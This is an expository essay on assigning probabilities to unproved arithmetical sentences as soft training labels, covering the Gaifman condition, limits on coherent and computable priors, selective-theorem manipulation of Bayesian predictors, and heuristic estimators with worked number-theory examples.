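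*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) studies a general version of this method. Suppose PA proves that at most a fraction δ of the members of a finite set lack some property. The builder may then pick a member at random and add the axiom that it has the property. The builder can repeat this with other sets and properties, as long as the δ values add up to at most ε. The probability that the final theory contains a false sentence is then at most ε.

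Their conservation theorem shows that the method does not help with any sentence chosen in advance. If the random axioms make a particular sentence provable with probability greater than ε, then PA already proves that sentence. For example, suppose the set has 1,000 members, PA proves that at most 10 of them lack the property, and the axioms for 11 of them would each imply Goldbach's conjecture. At least one of those 11 members must have the property, so PA can prove the conjecture by considering the 11 cases. If PA does not prove the conjecture, at most 10 of the 1,000 axioms can imply it, so the chance of drawing one is no higher than the 1% error the builder has already accepted.

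The random axioms provide new true labels, but mainly for sentences about the random strings. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that axioms of this type for one suitable string of each length would be enough to prove every true Π1 sentence. For most strings, however, the enlarged theory stays weak.

Random axioms may also shorten the proofs of sentences that PA can already prove. The proof by cases can be exponentially longer than the proof that uses a random axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if there were always an ordinary proof of length at most polynomial in the length of the random-axiom proof, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. A builder with a limited proof budget could therefore use random axioms to label some theorems that an ordinary search would miss, with a small, known chance of error.

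## Why consistent probabilities cannot match truth at every level

A random completion of PA can give false labels because some completions describe nonstandard models. The Gaifman condition excludes those models. If a predictor's outputs satisfied both this condition and the usual laws of probability, they would match the truth for every arithmetical sentence. But no program can produce such outputs, even if it can revise them indefinitely, and weaker requirements also have drawbacks.

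### The Gaifman condition

The Gaifman condition links a general claim to its instances:

P(some number has φ) = lim P(one of 0, 1, …, n has φ) as n → ∞

Equivalently, the probability that every number has φ is the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it. The ordinary laws of probability don't imply this, because they allow a lottery with one ticket for every natural number in which some ticket is certain to win but each has probability 0 of winning. The Gaifman condition rules out such a lottery.

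It also lets repeated observations confirm a general claim. Suppose someone gives "all swans are white" a probability of 0.1, and gives "the first n swans are white" a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/n. After n white swans, the probability that all swans are white is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

The probability of the general claim is 0.5 after 9 white swans and about 0.99 after 900. If the probability that the first n swans are white levels off at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.1, the condition fails. The probability of the general claim can then never rise above 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, however many white swans appear.

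Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved that as evidence accumulates, the probability of any hypothesis in their language tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with probability 0. The result requires evidence detailed enough to tell any two worlds apart. They do not estimate how long convergence takes.

A learner also needs to avoid ruling out hypotheses too early, because one with probability 0 can never recover. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) consider requiring every sentence true in some model to have positive probability, but this conflicts with the Gaifman condition. In arithmetic, for example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some nonstandard models, but the Gaifman condition forces its probability to 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore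 require positive probability only for sentences true in a model where any property that fails at all fails for something the language can name. They prove that some probabilities satisfy both this weaker requirement and the Gaifman condition, and that these probabilities can confirm true general claims in the limit. However, no program can compute such probabilities for arithmetic.

### How the condition fixes every truth value

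Suppose a probability function gives every theorem of PA probability 1, obeys the laws of probability, and satisfies the Gaifman condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows by induction on the arithmetical hierarchy that the function gives probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one.

PA proves or refutes every sentence with only bounded quantifiers, so these sentences get the right values. Suppose every instance of a sentence of the form "some number has φ" also has the right value already.

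- If the sentence is true, some number k has φ, and that instance has probability 1. The general claim follows from it, so it also has probability 1.
- If the sentence is false, every instance has probability 0. So does any claim that one of the first n numbers has φ, because its probability is at most the sum of n zeros. By the Gaifman condition, the general claim has probability 0.

The same argument handles "every number has φ" when applied to its negation, "some number lacks φ". Each extra quantifier takes one more step of the induction, so the induction covers every arithmetical sentence.

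Mercier and colleagues start the induction at Σ1 because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so those sentences get probability 1. A false Σ1 sentence that PA does not refute, such as "PA is inconsistent", gets probability 0 only because of the Gaifman condition.

A predictor that met all these requirements would have no uncertainty about arithmetic. It would assign exactly 0 or 1 to the twin prime conjecture and to every claim about a digit of π. The requirements therefore cannot help a developer choose a soft label for an open conjecture, because the only value they permit is its unknown truth value.

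Mercier and colleagues also claim that the condition follows if one considers only structures whose objects are the ordinary natural numbers. This is correct for purely arithmetical sentences, because there is only one such structure and it fixes every truth value. But if the language can also describe observations, the claim needs the further assumption that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive cases. The infinite lottery, for example, breaks the condition even though its tickets are all ordinary natural numbers.

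### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. If a formula did, Gödel's coding technique would give a sentence S equivalent to "the probability of S is below 1/2". S could not be true, because its probability would then be 1, and it could not be false, because its probability would then be 0.

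Tarski's theorem shows that neither ordinary programs nor limit computable functions, which have definitions at level Δ2, can give correct labels at every level of the hierarchy. The same is true of procedures that take several limits one after another, because they have definitions at some higher level. A builder could use such procedures to define correct labels up to any fixed level, but no fixed number of limits would cover every level.

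Gaifman and Snir knew about this obstacle. They were mainly interested in observations, such as whether the nth toss of a coin lands heads, and they treated the truths of arithmetic as known background. They therefore call a probability definable if a formula defines its values for simple combinations of observations, such as "toss 13 lands heads and toss 14 does not". Those values determine the probabilities of all other sentences. By this standard, the distribution for a fair coin is computable, even though it gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0 or 1 that nobody can calculate.

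Mercier and colleagues object that this definition excludes the arithmetical sentences that made the language worth using. The definition may be a reasonable compromise for a scientist who wants to learn about coins, but it is useless for building a training set of mathematical sentences because it excludes every sentence in that set.

### Coherent probabilities without the condition

Mercier and colleagues next drop the Gaifman condition and require only that the probabilities obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of PA probability 1. Such probabilities exist at level Δ2. The simplest example gives probability 1 to the sentences in one limit computable completion of PA and 0 to the rest.

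New evidence cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, so Mercier and colleagues also mix several completions. Suppose one completion, with weight 0.7, contains Goodstein's theorem, and another, with weight 0.3, contains "PA is inconsistent". Goodstein's theorem then has probability 0.7. Learning that PA is consistent would raise this to 1, because it rules out the second completion. With only two completions, though, learning whether any one sentence on which they disagree is true would settle all the others.

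None of these probability functions is computable. Suppose a program could calculate one to any desired accuracy. Another program could then go through a list of all sentences and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything chosen so far positive. At least one of the two choices always works, and a good enough approximation will eventually reveal one that does. A set of sentences with positive joint probability cannot contradict PA, so the second program would print a consistent completion of PA, which no program can do.

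A program that could only approach each probability from below would not avoid this. Since P(S) = 1 − P(not S), a lower bound on P(not S) gives an upper bound on P(S), and the two bounds on P(S) would converge to its exact value.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability no more useful in practice than having no definition at all. At any finite stage, nobody knows how far the current value is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with statistics, where researchers also rely on results that hold only in the limit but often know how fast their estimates improve. No comparable rate is available here. Conditional probabilities don't help either, because each is a ratio of two limit computable numbers.

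This is a good argument against copying the values at some moment and treating them as final labels, but limit computable labels are not as useless as an undefinable function. If a builder keeps updating the training set, a limit computable 0/1 label for any particular sentence will be wrong only finitely often, whereas an undefinable function has no procedure to run. Some limit computable labels are also informative before the limit. For example, a 0 from the "true so far" rule is final.

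### Trusting every true Π1 sentence

One could try keeping only the first step of the Gaifman condition. If every even number anyone checks is a sum of two primes, it seems reasonable for a predictor's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture to approach 1. Applied to all true Π1 sentences, this requirement would also make the predictor's confidence approach 1 that each consistent theory with a computable list of axioms is consistent.

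Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a limit on consistent probabilities at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released their report in 2014. According to MIRI's *New report*, they proved that if a computable sequence of probability assignments satisfies some plausible coherence properties and its probability for every true Π1 sentence approaches 1, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

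A short argument shows how this happens. Let P_t(S) be the probability that a program gives S on day t, and assume the following:

- The probability of every sentence converges as t grows.
- The limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence.
- The limits obey the laws of probability, and theorems of PA have limit 1.

Gödel's coding technique gives a sentence S equivalent to "for every k and every day s, there is a later day t on which P_t(S) is below 1/k". S is therefore true exactly when its own probability keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0. For any given k and t, it is possible to check whether P_t(S) is below 1/k, so S is a Π2 sentence.

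Suppose S is false. Then for some particular k and s, the probability of S is at least 1/k on every day after s. This claim is a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. The claim implies "not S", whose limiting probability must also be 1, so the limit for S is 0. This contradicts the probability of S staying at or above 1/k after day s. So S is true, which means its probability keeps returning close to 0. Since the probability converges, its limit is 0.

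The formula for S is not much longer than the program, so it can be short. For each k and s, PA proves that a suitable day exists, because running the program finds one. The predictor's probability for every instance of S therefore goes to 1, yet its probability for S itself goes to 0.

Each way of avoiding this result gives up one of the assumptions:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Logical inductor | certainty about every true Π1 sentence |
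| Probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition | computability, even in the limit |
| "True so far" for Π1 sentences, the matching rule for Σ1, and 0.5 for all others | the laws of probability |

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the consistency of PA, for example, stays below 1. The last method breaks the laws of probability because a true Π1 sentence about a particular number can imply a Σ2 sentence, which this method leaves at 0.5. Giving up convergence would help less. The probability of S could then rise after each fall, but by the same argument it would still come arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

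The third method is probably the least harmful for a training set, because a builder can tolerate some incoherent labels more easily than a label that is certain and wrong. The theorem doesn't show that a coherent predictor would reject any familiar Π2 sentence. S is about the predictor itself, and the argument gives no reason to expect a low probability for the twin prime conjecture.

### Moving a probability with true theorems

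Mercier and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper that a predictor could respect only the logical links it has already learned. Such a predictor can start with a computable prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees any proofs, and use Bayes' rule to update on each new theorem.

Demski and Scott Garrabrant showed that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can push such a predictor's probabilities up or down almost at will, without revealing anything false. This holds for any computable prior that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives every theorem a positive probability.

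For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies the weak Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 from such a number leaves an even number greater than 2. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the weak conjecture in 2013. Suppose a predictor that doesn't account for this implication gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.5, and gives the weak conjecture a probability of only 0.4 if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

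| | Before learning the implication | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach true, weak version true | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Goldbach true, weak version false | 0.3 | 0 |
| Goldbach false | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Learning the implication removes the second row, so the probability of Goldbach's conjecture falls from 0.5 to 0.29. This is sensible for someone who doubts the weak conjecture. Mathematicians may similarly become less confident in the axiom of choice when they learn it implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original.

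The general proof relies on the fact that, for any sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem t of PA to which the predictor assigns a conditional probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, a program could separate all theorems of PA from all refutable sentences by comparing their conditional probabilities given x with 1/2. This is impossible for the same reason that no program can print a completion.

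Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Updating on this implication removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x, and leaves the cases where x is false unchanged. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. Ten such theorems would lower the probability of x from 50% to below 0.1%. To raise the probability instead, one can reveal theorems of the form "c implies x", where PA refutes c but the predictor does not yet know this.

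If x is independent of PA, this can go on forever and the probability of x may never converge. If PA settles x, the predictor could still assign a high probability to the wrong answer until x is proved or disproved. Updating on the fact that someone has proved t, rather than on t itself, does not solve the problem.

### A prior that always converges

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of making the probabilities converge. His predictor acts as if sentences arrive one at a time from Demski's sampling process, each drawn from a fixed distribution μ. But its consistency check is much weaker than Demski's because it uses only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can do this check with truth tables, so it can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy.

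The crucial change is in how the predictor updates. When a theorem t arrives, the predictor conditions on t being the next announcement, not just on t being true. However many implications it has seen, x could still be the next draw. So as long as the announcements have not settled x,

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x)

and no choice of theorems can push the probability beyond these limits.

To see why the probability also converges, we can choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and leaves out a total weight of less than 1% of μ(x). Then unless x becomes impossible, nature is over 99% likely to draw x, or settle it earlier, before drawing anything outside the set. The announcements can reveal only finitely many truth-table relations among the sentences in the set. Once the last of these has appeared, later theorems can hardly change the probability of x. Leaving less weight outside the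 set makes the possible change as small as we like, so the probability converges.

The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these are the theorems of PA, the limit is a probability distribution over completions of PA, so it has the same limitations as other coherent probabilities.

One objection is that the guaranteed limits are too weak for most sentences. The weights in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and every other sentence has a lower limit below 1%. If the weight of a sentence halves with each additional symbol, a sentence of 100 symbols has a lower limit of less than 10^(−30), which is no protection in practice. Choosing which sentences to protect would also be arbitrary in a family such as the claims about individual digits of π, where infinitely many sentences seem equally important.

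The proof of convergence still applies to every sentence, so no sentence's probability can swing back and forth forever. But the proof gives no useful bound on how many large swings may occur before the probability settles. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a version that draws programs instead of sentences, which might help with the arbitrary choice of protected sentences, but not with the swings.

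### The order of training examples

An exact Bayesian who conditions on a fixed, finite list of theorems reaches the same final probabilities in any order. The order in which theorems are proved still affects a training set, because it determines which ones are included before the cutoff. A training set of theorems proved by a certain date could have contained different theorems if mathematics had developed differently. Shuffling the examples does not remove this effect, because it does not add the missing theorems.

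Suppose many researchers study the consequences of one open conjecture, so the training set contains hundreds of theorems of the form "the conjecture implies t". Every label is correct, but a predictor that gives many of these consequences low probabilities may learn to give the conjecture a low probability too, even if someone later proves all the consequences. Many theorems of the form "c implies the conjecture" could raise its probability instead.

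A builder can reduce this risk by choosing theorems with a fixed random rule that ignores which conjectures are open. This makes Eisenstat's assumption about nature roughly true. If that is impossible, the builder can train several predictors on different selections of theorems and compare their outputs for the same unsettled sentence. If the outputs differ widely, they depend more on the selection than on any evidence about the sentence. Ordinary training is not exact Bayesian updating, so the outputs of a neural network trained in a single pass may also depend on the order of the theorems, and the builder should vary that order too.

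## Heuristic estimates as targets for unproved sentences

Nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, but number theorists generally believe it, partly because a rough calculation of how many twin primes there should be agrees closely with the actual counts. A developer could use similar calculations to choose soft labels for sentences that nobody has proved or disproved.

### The presumption of independence

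By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or 1 in 13.8 for N = 1,000,000. Nobody can prove how often n and n + 2 are both prime. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the usual way to estimate this. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we multiply the probabilities, and we revise the estimate if someone later finds a relation. For twin primes, this gives a probability of 1/ln² N for each n, or an estimated 5,239 pairs below a million.

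One relation is that n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. For an odd prime p, independence gives a probability of (1 − 1/p)² that p divides neither number. The true value is 1 − 2/p, because p never divides both. The correction for p is therefore

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

The correction is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5, and closer to 1 for larger primes. Together with the factor of 2, the corrections multiply to about 1.32. Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, so summing 1/ln² n over each n is more accurate.

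| Calculation | Twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Independence, with the same density throughout | 5,239 |
| With corrections for small divisors | 6,917 |
| With the density adjusted for each n as well | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The last estimate is 1% too high. If the pairs occurred at random, the count would typically vary by about 90, so an error of 79 is not surprising. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows. If we treat each possible pair as an independent random event, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many pairs.

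A similar calculation applies to Goldbach's conjecture. An even number n is the sum of two positive whole numbers in n/2 ways, ignoring order, and in each case the chance that both are prime is at least about 1/ln² n. Corrections for small divisors raise the expected number of prime pairs by a factor of at least 1.32. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. An even number just above that limit should be the sum of two primes in at least 1.4 × 10^15 ways, so the chance that it has none is about e^(−1.4 × 10^15). The chances for all larger even numbers add up to less than 10^(−6 × 10^14).

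Nobody should be that confident in Goldbach's conjecture, because the figure is right only if the calculation has left nothing out. Christiano and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance from the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate, and these probabilities measure only the first. For example, the simplest calculation also gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

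### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof according to fixed rules, but there are no comparable rules for the arguments above. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation concerned with AI safety, asked whether there could be. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a number X and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess for X. If X is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the output is a probability for the sentence. They ask for six properties:

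- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone who has a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

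The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "relates" precisely. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all six properties.

One example of a bad estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and outputs the midpoint of the best ones. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets the estimate 1/2. The four estimates add up to 2, although exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0. The presumption of independence would give 1/4 for each.

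### A simple version that fails

The best attempt by Christiano and colleagues, called cumulant propagation, estimates the average output of a calculation built from additions and multiplications. The inputs are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

The crudest approach calculates the average of each intermediate result and estimates the average of a product by multiplying the averages of its factors. For an input z with average 0 and variance 1, this estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when it is really 1. Tracking covariances, which measure how pairs of results vary together, fixes this mistake. Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups, measuring the part of a relationship that smaller groups do not explain. An argument in this system is a list of cumulants worth calculating, and the method treats all others as 0.

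Cumulant propagation has all the required properties except respect for proofs, because it can give a negative estimate for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z. If the covariance of X and Z is not on the list, the method takes it to be 0 and calculates

average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the answer to 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to make such guesses for larger groups. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard the information behind it, and the estimates would no longer add up correctly.

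Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They start with a list of quantities, each with a convincing informal argument for a particular value. It should be possible to write each argument in the estimator's formal language so that the output is close to that value and stays close whatever other arguments an opponent adds. A designer could cheat by storing the answers in the estimator, so a fair test needs examples the designer has not seen.

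The mathematician Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that includes each number n with probability 1/ln n. This model omits the corrections for small divisors. One way to add them is to let an argument prove any fact about the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that this rule admits spurious arguments, because someone who chooses the facts freely could reach any conclusion.

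### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any digit is known, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

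Two conditions, iterated estimation and error orthogonality, make the principle precise. Suppose the estimator has been given only the proof about √101 and must estimate what its answer will be once it is also given the proof about √102. Iterated estimation requires this estimate to equal its current answer, 90.5. If the estimate were higher, the current answer should already have been higher. Error orthogonality requires the expected error to be unrelated to the estimator's estimates of other quantities from the same arguments. Otherwise, adding a multiple of one of those estimates would improve the answer.

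Both conditions concern how the estimator estimates its own output, which makes them hard to use when designing an estimator. A programmer might also satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions about that output, without improving any other estimate.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average over many similar problems. If Y is the true value, G the estimate and X some other quantity that is easy to compute, the requirement is

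average of (Y − G) × X = 0

Linear regression can combine several estimates into one that meets this requirement for each of them. But even with two estimates, finding the exact weights can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In another of their examples, regression sometimes produced a negative estimate for a quantity that must be positive. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

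The result matters for training because minimising squared error pushes a predictor towards the same requirement. A network could meet this requirement on average over a large training set and still give impossible answers to individual questions.

### The no-coincidence principle

Heuristic estimators have particular trouble with claims about every number. Unless the chance of an exception shrinks quickly, multiplying infinitely many probabilities gives 0. Christiano and colleagues note that the consistency of ZFC has this problem. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each had its own small chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. A good estimator would need an argument about the structure of the axioms to give ZFC's consistency a reasonable probability, and it is unclear what that argument would be.

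If some general claims are true for no reason, no argument could raise their labels, which would stay near 0. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Christiano and colleagues think past cases support him. For example, in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation, although their proof of the pattern relies on unproved assumptions.

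Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are calculations on bits in which different inputs always give different outputs. Consider a circuit that works on 3n bits, and say that it avoids zeros if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so the chance that none does is about

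(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10 this is e^(−1,024). Some circuits do avoid zeros for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program with two properties. For every circuit that avoids zeros, some reasonably short explanation makes the program accept the circuit. For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes the program accept. The program may wrongly accept some circuits, so an accepted explanation would be evidence rather than proof.

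An earlier version of the computational no-coincidence conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. The Alignment Research Center dropped it because a program could pass by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. A version about counting triangles in random graphs turned out to be true, but for a rather uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, the version about reversible circuits implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

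An efficient checking program probably has to make some mistakes. One that never did would imply NP = coNP, meaning that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof of that fact, and most computer scientists doubt this. The Alignment Research Center thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit avoids zeros by chance.

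### From an estimate to a soft label

To label a sentence, a dataset builder would choose some heuristic arguments, run the estimator on them and record the output. Since no satisfactory general estimator exists, the builder would have to use a calculation designed for a particular family of sentences. For example, the label for "a twin prime pair starts between 10,001 and 10,100" could be the chance of at least one such pair, which is 1 − e^(−m) if the expected number of pairs is m and they occur independently.

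| Arguments supplied | Expected pairs | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Density of primes and independence | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| The same, with corrections for small divisors | 1.56 | 0.79 |
| A complete list of the primes in the range | 4 | 1 |

Each new argument replaces the old label. The final row is an ordinary proof, which settles the sentence.

Heuristic estimates could label many sentences that a proof search cannot. Christiano and colleagues sampled unsolved problems in number theory from Wikipedia and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged their own arguments and had no formal rules to check them against.

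The method may also provide labels for sentences that are true but unprovable. Suppose a complicated function f outputs 0 or 1 for each number, with no apparent pattern, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1s. If the outputs were fair coin flips, the claim would fail with probability less than 10^(−28), so the heuristic label is practically 1. A proof would have to use some special structure in f, and f may have none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that ordinary-looking unprovable sentences of this type are very common, though it would usually be impossible to prove that they are unprovable.

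A predictor trained on these labels learns the estimates given by the builder's arguments, averaged over the sentences it cannot tell apart. It could be useful on a new conjecture if it learned to carry out similar calculations itself. But if the builder consistently overlooked some type of argument, the labels would not train the predictor to take it into account.

A soft label of 0.79 is not wrong merely because the sentence turns out to be false. It is wrong if it doesn't follow from the arguments, for example because someone forgot the correction for divisibility by 3. A label can also follow correctly from the arguments and still be misleading because an important one is missing. To allow for this, the builder could adapt the formula for unchecked proofs:

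(1 − d) × h + d × r

where h is the heuristic estimate, d is the chance that a missing argument would overturn it, and r is the probability of the sentence in that case. If h is 1, d is 0.03 and r is 0, the label is 0.97. The estimator does not supply d, so the builder has to estimate it from how often similar arguments have failed.

### Testing the estimates on settled sentences

A builder could test the labels by calculating them for a thousand ranges like the one above, then counting the twin primes in each range and comparing. If only 60% of the sentences with labels near 0.79 were true, the calculation would be missing something. A proper scoring rule could also show whether an additional argument improves the labels overall.

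Such a test covers only claims about finite ranges. It supports the estimated density of twin primes, but cannot directly check the label for the claim that there are infinitely many of them. Checking labels against settled conjectures would test general claims more directly, but settled conjectures are a biased sample.

Tests can also provide evidence that the estimator does not use. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deductive estimators, which work out consequences from definitions and do not generalise from examples. Suppose a sum has an enormous number of terms, each with an expected value of 0, and 1,000 terms chosen at random all turn out to equal 7. A deductive estimator raises its estimate of the total by 7,000, while a statistician would conclude that nearly all the other terms are probably 7 as well. If the labels are meant to predict truth, the builder should also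 use the statistician's reasoning.

### Cubes that sum to a cube

The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ shows how badly a heuristic estimate can fail. Fix a, and consider only values of b up to a. The sum then lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ numbers. It contains a numbers of the form aⁿ + bⁿ and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a perfect nth powers. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of matches is about

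(2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2)

For n = 4, adding this up over all a gives a small total, and Christiano and colleagues put the chance of any solution at 2.8%. They then revise it several times:

- Checking a = 6 by hand finds no solution, which lowers the chance to 2.3%.
- A solution in which a and b share a factor would imply a smaller solution, which lowers it to 1.4%.
- The sums and the fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
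- Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

None of these changes is dramatic, and checking a modest number of cases leaves only a 0.01% chance of a solution for any exponent above 3. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s confirmed that there are none.

For n = 3 the formula gives about 0.26/a, and the sum over all a is infinite. The estimated probability that a solution exists is therefore 1, though solutions should be rare. The expected number is about one for a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. The chance of that is about e^(−3), or 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. A deductive estimator would keep its estimate at 1, because the expected number of larger solutions is still infinite.

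In fact there are no solutions. A formula turns any solution into a larger one that is not a multiple of it, and closer analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones. The estimate treated each new value of a as an independent chance of a solution, but they all depended on the small cases. Once someone supplies this argument, the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

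The same kind of estimate correctly contradicts Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. It predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Labels based on the heuristic estimates would have been right for this equation and wrong for the one with cubes, although the two estimates look much alike.

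### Primes in short intervals

Cramér's random model predicts the number of primes in a short interval. For an interval that starts at x and has length (ln x)^k, where k is a fixed number greater than 2, the expected number is the length divided by ln x. In the model, the actual number divided by the expected number almost surely tends to 1 as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false for the real primes. For every such k, infinitely many of these intervals contain more primes than expected by at least a fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain fewer by at least a fixed percentage.

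The reason is that every number in a run of consecutive integers can have a small prime divisor. For example, let P = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Each of these four primes divides Pk + j exactly when it divides j, and every j from 2 to 10 is divisible by at least one of them, so Pk + 2 to Pk + 10 are all composite for every k ≥ 1. Similarly, if P is the product of all primes up to a large number z, then Pk + 2 to Pk + z are all composite.

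Among the z² numbers that follow a multiple of P, the jth has no prime factor up to z exactly when j is 1 or a prime between z and z². The share of such numbers is about 0.50/ln z, compared with about 0.56/ln z among all whole numbers. These intervals therefore have about 11% fewer candidates for primes than usual, and Maier showed that on average the number of primes falls in proportion. Intervals of some other lengths have more candidates than usual.

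For a sufficiently long interval, a builder who relied on Cramér's model would give a label near 0 to "this interval has at least 10% fewer primes than expected". But the sentence is true for infinitely many intervals of slightly more than (ln x)² numbers. A test on random intervals would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because intervals that start near a multiple of P are extremely rare. Once someone points out where the interval starts, the estimate is easy to correct by counting the candidates directly.

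The 0.56 in this calculation also affects a common heuristic for the density of primes. Christiano and colleagues derive 1/ln x by treating divisibility by each smaller prime as independent and solving the resulting equation for the density. But multiplying 1 − 1/p over the actual primes below a million gives 4.1%, while about 7.2% of numbers near a million are prime. Divisibility by large primes is far from independent, because a number cannot have two prime factors larger than its square root. An estimate can therefore have the right formula and still rest on an assumption that fails numerically.

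### Selective arguments

A selection of correct arguments can mislead an estimator, just as a selection of theorems can mislead a predictor. In the earlier example of the sum of twenty digits, the true total is 78 and the estimate without any proofs is 90. Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If someone proves the values of only those nine, the estimator adds 4.5 for each of the other eleven and gets 109.5. If someone proves only the eleven smaller digits, which add up to 18, the estimate is 58.5.

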